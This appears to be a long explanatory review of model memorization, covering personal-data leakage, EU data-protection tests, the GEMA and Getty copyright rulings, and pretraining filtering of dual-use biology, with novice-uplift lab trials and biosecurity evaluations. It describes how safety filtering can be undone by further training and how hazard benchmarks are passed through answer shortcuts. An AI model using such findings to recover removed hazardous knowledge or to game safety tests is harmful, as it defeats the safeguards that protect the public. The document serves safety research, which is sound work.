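When prompted with the preceding text, the model succeeded only a few times, mostly when the prompt contained strong cues. For email addresses, the average cue score was 0.90 when the model succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with a score below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

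The answers to questions about named people looked like guesses too. Most of the correct email addresses closely followed the person's name, and about 80% were at Gmail. In languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the models succeeded only when the prompt spelled the name in Latin letters. All 12 correct phone numbers were in Russian, and every prompt for them included an email address that contained the digits.

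Luo and colleagues also compared details from the training data with similar details the models had never seen. In both groups, the models gave higher probabilities to answers with stronger clues, and the trends were very similar. This is their most convincing evidence, because memorization should have raised the probabilities only for details in the training data. They also tried eight methods of detecting whether a text containing an email address had been in the training data, and none did much better than chance.

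The study is a good reason to distrust leak counts that don't control for cues. It is less convincing as evidence that models memorize almost no personal information. A high cue score doesn't rule out memorization, since a model may have stored an address that also follows a common pattern. Excluding high-scoring cases therefore removes some memorized information along with the guesses.

General requests also produced 2,074 real phone numbers, even though the rate was only 0.28%. Luo and colleagues note that many of the generated details were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@", and some of the numbers may have matched by chance. But a low overall rate doesn't make the disclosure less harmful to a person whose private number is among them.

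They studied only pre-training, in models with at most 13 billion weights. Fine-tuning may be riskier because developers often train repeatedly on a small set of data, which may include customers' records. Mireshghallah and Li agree that people have exaggerated the danger from pre-training text, but they cite a 2025 study in which fine-tuning raised memorization rates from 0–5% to 60–75%.

For the person whose information is involved, how much the person asking learns can matter more than whether the model remembered or guessed. If the prompt already contained six digits of a seven-digit number, a model that supplies the last one reveals very little. But a model can reveal a great deal without remembering anything, for example by working out someone's illness from a shopping list.

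### How regulators define the question

Data protection law in the European Union applies to personal data, meaning information about a person who can be identified. If a trained model contains no such data, the law may not apply to the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set out a test for this in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

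- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to

The assessment has to consider every method the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case, and developers have to provide the evidence. A model designed to supply personal data about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

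This test is much broader than a memorization rate. It would cover a birthplace given in new words or a phone number pieced together from ten records, even if the model repeated no sentence from its corpus. The opinion also notes that a model may produce inaccurate personal data because it has inferred them statistically. A low recitation rate is therefore useful evidence, but it can't establish anonymity by itself.

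However, the test covers only inferences about people whose data the developers used for training. If an assistant reveals from a user's stored notes that the user has diabetes, the model could still be anonymous, but the company running the assistant would be processing personal data and would therefore have to follow the law.

The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg had taken a different position in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that language models do not store personal data. It said a model holds fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, not records about individuals. It concluded that people could ask a company to correct what its chatbot outputs about them, but not to correct the model itself.

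Hamburg was right that a model has no file on Ilse Marn that someone could open or delete, but that doesn't settle whether anyone can get information about her out of the model. The EDPB accepts that models usually contain no separate records, but adds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects and may still be obtainable. The EDPB's approach is more useful, because a person whose phone number a chatbot gives to strangers is no better off if the number was stored as probabilities.

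### Patterns that contain a song

The same disagreement arose in a copyright case about song lyrics. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI after finding that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs, exactly or with small changes. Simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", were enough. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and do not store specific training data.

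A regional court in Munich ruled mostly in GEMA's favour in its case against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court found the song lyrics "reproducibly contained" in OpenAI's models and held that this counted as copying. The judges did not know exactly what was in the training data, but they compared the outputs with the original songs and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the similarity to be a coincidence. The judgment was not final, and Meese thought an appeal very likely.

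Days earlier, the High Court in London had dismissed a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The Decoder reports that the court ruled the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not contain or reproduce the pictures. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, so their rulings don't necessarily conflict on the technical facts.

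OpenAI's description and the Munich court's finding can both be largely true of the same model. Its weights are numbers, and most of what they encode is general, because a model has room to store only a small part of its corpus. But they can also encode a pattern so specific that only one text fits it. If the weights make each word of "Atemlos" almost certain given the words before it, the model can output the whole chorus, even though the chorus isn't stored as text.

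OpenAI's claim goes too far only if it means that no specific text can be recovered from the model. The nine songs are evidence that some can, but not that the model has stored most of the other songs in its training data. The model could have memorized all nine even if its average memorization rate were extremely low.

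## What does hazardous text in the training data say about what a model can do?

Whether a model contains particular words matters in a copyright case, but for text about a dangerous subject, such as research on disease-causing viruses, what someone could do with the model's help matters more. People often judge this from the training corpus or from what the model can recite, but either can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

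| Evidence | Mistaken conclusion | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus contains a hazardous text | The model can do what the text describes (overestimate) | The model may have retained little of the text, or may be unable to apply it |
| The model recites the text | The model can do what the text describes (overestimate) | A model can recite Oderby's calendar rule and still get January dates wrong |
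| The model can't recite the text | The model can't help with the subject (underestimate) | The model may know the facts in other words |
| The model answers a question about the text wrongly | The model never learned the fact (underestimate) | The model may have encoded the fact and be able to recall it after some reasoning steps |
| The developers removed the text before training | The model can't help with the subject (underestimate) | Other documents may teach the same thing, or a user may put the text in the prompt |

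Developers who overestimate how much hazardous text adds to a model's abilities may delete useful science from the corpus for little benefit. If they underestimate it, they may release the model without other safeguards, and they can't take back the weights if they publish them.

### Training a model without the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing hazardous text from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full corpus and others on versions without most of the text on dual-use biology, meaning research that could help both medicine and weapons. The design resembles the test for counterfactual memorization, but it removes a whole subject instead of one document.

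Their strong filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. It removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage of training. In tests on labelled documents, the filter caught about 98% of those on the target subject, but around half of the documents it caught were harmless. The harmless share of what it removed from the real corpus was probably much higher, since dual-use biology makes up far less than 8% of the web.

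The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. They changed the test in two ways to make it harder to pass by guessing.

| Test | Full corpus | Strong filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple-choice version | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, fill-in version | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25% |
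| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | – |

The filter removed more than 40% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version, and all of it on the fill-in version. General ability hardly changed. A model trained with a slightly weaker filter scored higher than the unfiltered model on the general tests, at 57.88%, so a half-point difference is probably not meaningful.

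The filtered models might have done worse only because the filter had also removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered model and a filtered one extra training on nearly 100,000 such questions, after removing any that contained terms on their list. Both models improved by about two points on the robust version, so the gap remained.

Filtering removed facts from the models but left them able to read about a subject and answer questions on it. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers, with the help of a language model, and asked each question with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. The edited OLMo 2 model similarly kept most of its open-book ability after losing much of its recall. A different safeguard, applied after pre-training, made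 the models worse at using such passages, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. Restoring the missing knowledge this way took much more training than undoing the safeguards developers usually add after pre-training.

*Deep Ignorance* is therefore strong evidence that removing documents can keep a model from learning facts. It did not measure skill, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their questions test knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to create one. Their models were also weak for their size, because training stopped soon after the unfiltered model could answer half of the original questions. A stronger model might infer more from the text that remains.

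### Passing a test without knowing the subject

Multiple-choice tests are a common way to measure hazardous knowledge, but a model can often pick the right answer without having that knowledge. Suppose a test asks why Oderby's year begins in March, and the options are "the weather", "a royal order", "a tax" and "the town counts its years from the opening of its mill, which took place on the first of that month". Someone who has never heard of Oderby would probably choose the last option because it is the longest and most specific.

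Always choosing the longest answer also works on WMDP-Bio, where it gets 46% of the questions right, nearly twice the rate of random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues gave three strong models the answer options without the questions, and the models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if they had guessed at random.

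The robust version leaves out those 405 questions. On the full test, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the model with the strong filter 39.9%. The lower scores on the robust version better reflect what the models had learned, though the models could still rule out unlikely options by comparing them.

The fill-in version does not show the model the options. The testers put each possible answer after the question in turn, calculate the probability the model assigns to it, correct for its length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make sense only if the options are shown, such as those with "both A and D" as an answer.

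The filtered model may have scored above chance on the robust version because of remaining shortcuts or because of partial knowledge, since models can usually recognize a fact before they can recall it. On the fill-in version, it scored at the level of guessing, so it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones in that format. But that format is harder and could miss weak knowledge.

The 405 questions can't all test only format, either. The unfiltered model scored 73.3% on them and the filtered model 49.1%, a gap of about 24 points, compared with about 8 points on the rest. If the models had picked answers only by length or style, removing biology from the corpus should have made little difference. Much of the gap more likely arises because many options are statements about biology, and a model trained on the subject can pick the true one without seeing the question.

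A higher score on a hazard test doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned more about the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to make them false, then added the false papers to the training of filtered models. They expected this to reduce the models' knowledge further, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to use shortcuts. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting.

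### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which two groups, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, removed toxic and other harmful text from their training data. After further training in safe behaviour, these models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models that had seen the text. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

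O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies to tendencies but not to knowledge. A tendency, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with a harmful request, doesn't require the precise information that a scientific fact does, and a model can learn that information only from the small share of documents that contain it. A model can't know that Ilse Marn comes from Hestrel without the Oderby notice or another source. But it could insult her without having read any insults about her, by combining her name with ordinary words.

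This explanation is plausible and fits Feldman's argument about rare examples, but it is based on comparing experiments that used different models, filters and tests. Nobody has removed both kinds of text from the same corpus in the same way and compared the effects.

We can also infer little about skills from the hypothesis. The models that Ruis and colleagues studied seemed to have learned to calculate slopes by training on many documents that demonstrated the method. If laboratory work depends partly on general scientific reasoning, filtering out one subject will leave most of the documents from which a model could learn that reasoning.

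### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents can miss short passages on the target subject in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to explain why they filter individual tokens.

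They chose to remove medicine because their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the corpus, and the training program skipped those tokens when adjusting the weights, much as the Goldfish Loss does. In some runs it also replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never saw them. They aimed to remove medical knowledge but keep knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

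Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect of filtering by how much computing it wasted:

> slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The slowdown grew with model size. For the largest models, it was more than 7,000-fold when the filter replaced tokens and about 30-fold when it removed whole documents. A model trained with the token filter thus predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. The 7,000 figure is probably approximate, because the models' training compute spanned only about two orders of magnitude. It therefore seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' trend below the smallest one trained.

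This measure tests how well a model predicts text, which is neither factual knowledge nor skill as defined here. Rathi and Radford also tested factual knowledge more directly. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. When the models trained with token filtering were asked common health questions without answer options, a language model judged their answers to be ten times less correct.

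Some of the exam questions describe a patient, so answering them takes more than reciting a fact. But a model can fail such a question because it lacks one fact about a drug, even if it could reason well about the case. The results show that the models had lost medical knowledge and could no longer apply it, but not whether they could have applied it if given the facts.

Rathi and Radford found no sign that filtering out medical knowledge made models harder to control. Models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text made models harder to control, so this result supports the distinction between knowledge and tendencies.

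### Removing the examples that teach a skill

A study of protein models comes closer to testing skill. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids much as an ordinary language model learns to predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They left various groups of viral proteins out of the training data, in the strictest case all viral proteins and their close relatives.

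They then tested the models on proteins kept out of training. The models had to fill in missing amino acids, predict how mutations would affect a protein, and, with the help of a simple classifier, predict which distant parts of a protein touch. These tasks fit the definition of a skill fairly well, because the answers weren't in the training data.

Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at all three tasks on viral proteins. For mutations, the researchers compared each model's predictions with laboratory measurements using a correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking. Leaving out all viral proteins lowered the largest model's correlation by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements, while its correlation stayed about the same across 186 sets from other organisms.

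The filtered models still improved on viral proteins with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones without training on any viral proteins, presumably by applying what they had learned from other proteins. The 36% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 13% to 60%, and most of the effect of filtering came from one family of viruses.

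In *Deep Ignorance*, removing documents from the training data reduced factual knowledge to the level of guessing on one test. In another experiment, removing viral proteins weakened a skill but did not eliminate it. This is what one would expect if a model has to learn arbitrary facts one by one but can carry a skill over from related cases. The experiments don't prove this, because they used different kinds of model and different measures.

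Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard. They add that their tests measure how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, not how much harm someone could do with it.

### When a task needs ten facts

Practical tasks usually require several facts at once, so an occasional failure of recall can matter more than a test score suggests. Suppose that a task needs ten facts, and that a model recalls each one correctly 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that it recalls all ten is

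> 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So a model that would score 95% on a test of these facts would have the complete set only about 60% of the time.

| Chance of recalling each fact | Chance of recalling all ten |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

A model's failures to recall different facts are unlikely to be independent. It will recall the full set more often, up to 95% of the time, if it tends to forget the same facts together, but only 50% of the time if it never forgets two at once. A user who can ask again or check the answers elsewhere will also do better than the figures in the table.

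This arithmetic helps explain how filtering could be useful even if it only makes recall less reliable. Reducing the chance of recalling each fact from 95% to 70% would cut the chance of recalling all ten from 60% to 3%. However, the benefit disappears if someone puts all ten facts in the prompt.

Giving a model the facts doesn't give it the skill to use them. If it carries out the procedure correctly only 30% of the time, even with every fact in front of it, it will succeed about 18% of the time from memory (0.60 × 0.30) and 30% of the time with the text, and more facts can't raise that 30%.

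Giving a model access to a text may also add more to what the model can do than to what the person using it can do. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly. In that case, the model helps mainly if it can find, explain or apply the information better than the person could alone.

### Questions about practical work

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an AI safety test like any other scientific experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims that supports. This is particularly useful for tests of laboratory skill, because most are written tests.

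Some test questions require troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment went wrong. This is closer to a skill than naming a fact is, provided the model hasn't seen the case before. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This is good evidence that the model could give an expert useful advice when asked, but it doesn't show whether a beginner would know what to ask or could follow the advice.

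*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had language models with beginners who had only ordinary internet access on computer-based biology tasks. Overall accuracy was about 5% without the models and more than 17% with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical virology, the average score was 0.051 without the models and 0.277 with them.

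On a virology test that required long written answers, however, the group without models scored 0.582 and the group with them scored 0.534, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A model can therefore help a beginner a lot with short questions about a subject without helping with a longer task in the same field.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in a real laboratory, that tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The trial had 153 participants, nearly all with very little experience of biology, who worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier public studies of this kind of hands-on work had at most ten. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the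 internet only.

The participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid accurately to keeping human cells alive. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. The models were among the best available in mid-2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and ran without the companies' filters for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

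| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a substantial benefit.

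So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. There were some signs that the models helped people make partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who got that far was higher in the group with models than in the group without.

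The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of that time did not help beginners a great deal. It is much weaker evidence about what those models could do, because a person had to ask the questions, judge the answers and carry out the work. People who used the models more were not noticeably more successful, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. This suggests that part of what they needed was easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

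#### Did the beginners or the models make the mistakes?

At first, the results seemed to show that the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the laboratory work, and they could make those choices entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models asked for the right materials, but only 12 completed the task.

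Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded in the practical part. Dividing by all 56, as if everyone had started with a good plan, gives 21%.

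The models' frequent bad advice about the plan partly caused the failures. The 41% figure may overstate how easy the practical work was, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that manual skill was the main barrier.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much worse than the newer ones. They think a new trial might find a larger benefit. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026, though advice that looks better on paper may not be more useful in a laboratory.

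Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people who work on biosecurity rely too heavily on beginners' lack of hands-on know-how as a safeguard. The trial gives this argument some support, because experts had expected the cell culture task to be difficult for this reason, yet more than half of the people without language models completed it. However, the low completion rate for the core tasks as a whole suggests that the barrier is real for longer work, even if it is lower than some people assume.

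### Tests that a model can't have seen

Newer tests try to measure practical judgment using unpublished data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, by Turner (2026), describes a test in which OpenAI gave a model 21 hypotheses from recent unpublished experiments and asked it to estimate how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. Another test measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

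*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used private laboratory records to test whether models can choose the next experiment. In each of the 20 tasks, a model receives the records that scientists had at the time and proposes what to do next. The testers compare its answer with what the scientists decided, using 20 to 22 criteria. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three models scored between 18% and 30%.

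The models were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. They seem to have had the facts but lacked the skill of deciding when to use them, a problem that a test of facts alone would not have revealed.

The scores may understate the models' judgment, because the laboratory's decision was not necessarily the only good one. Reilly and colleagues work for the company that created the test, and each model attempted each task only once. Still, the effect of the hints suggests that such a model might perform better in practice for experts than for beginners. An expert who already suspects what matters could supply the missing sentence, but a beginner probably couldn't.
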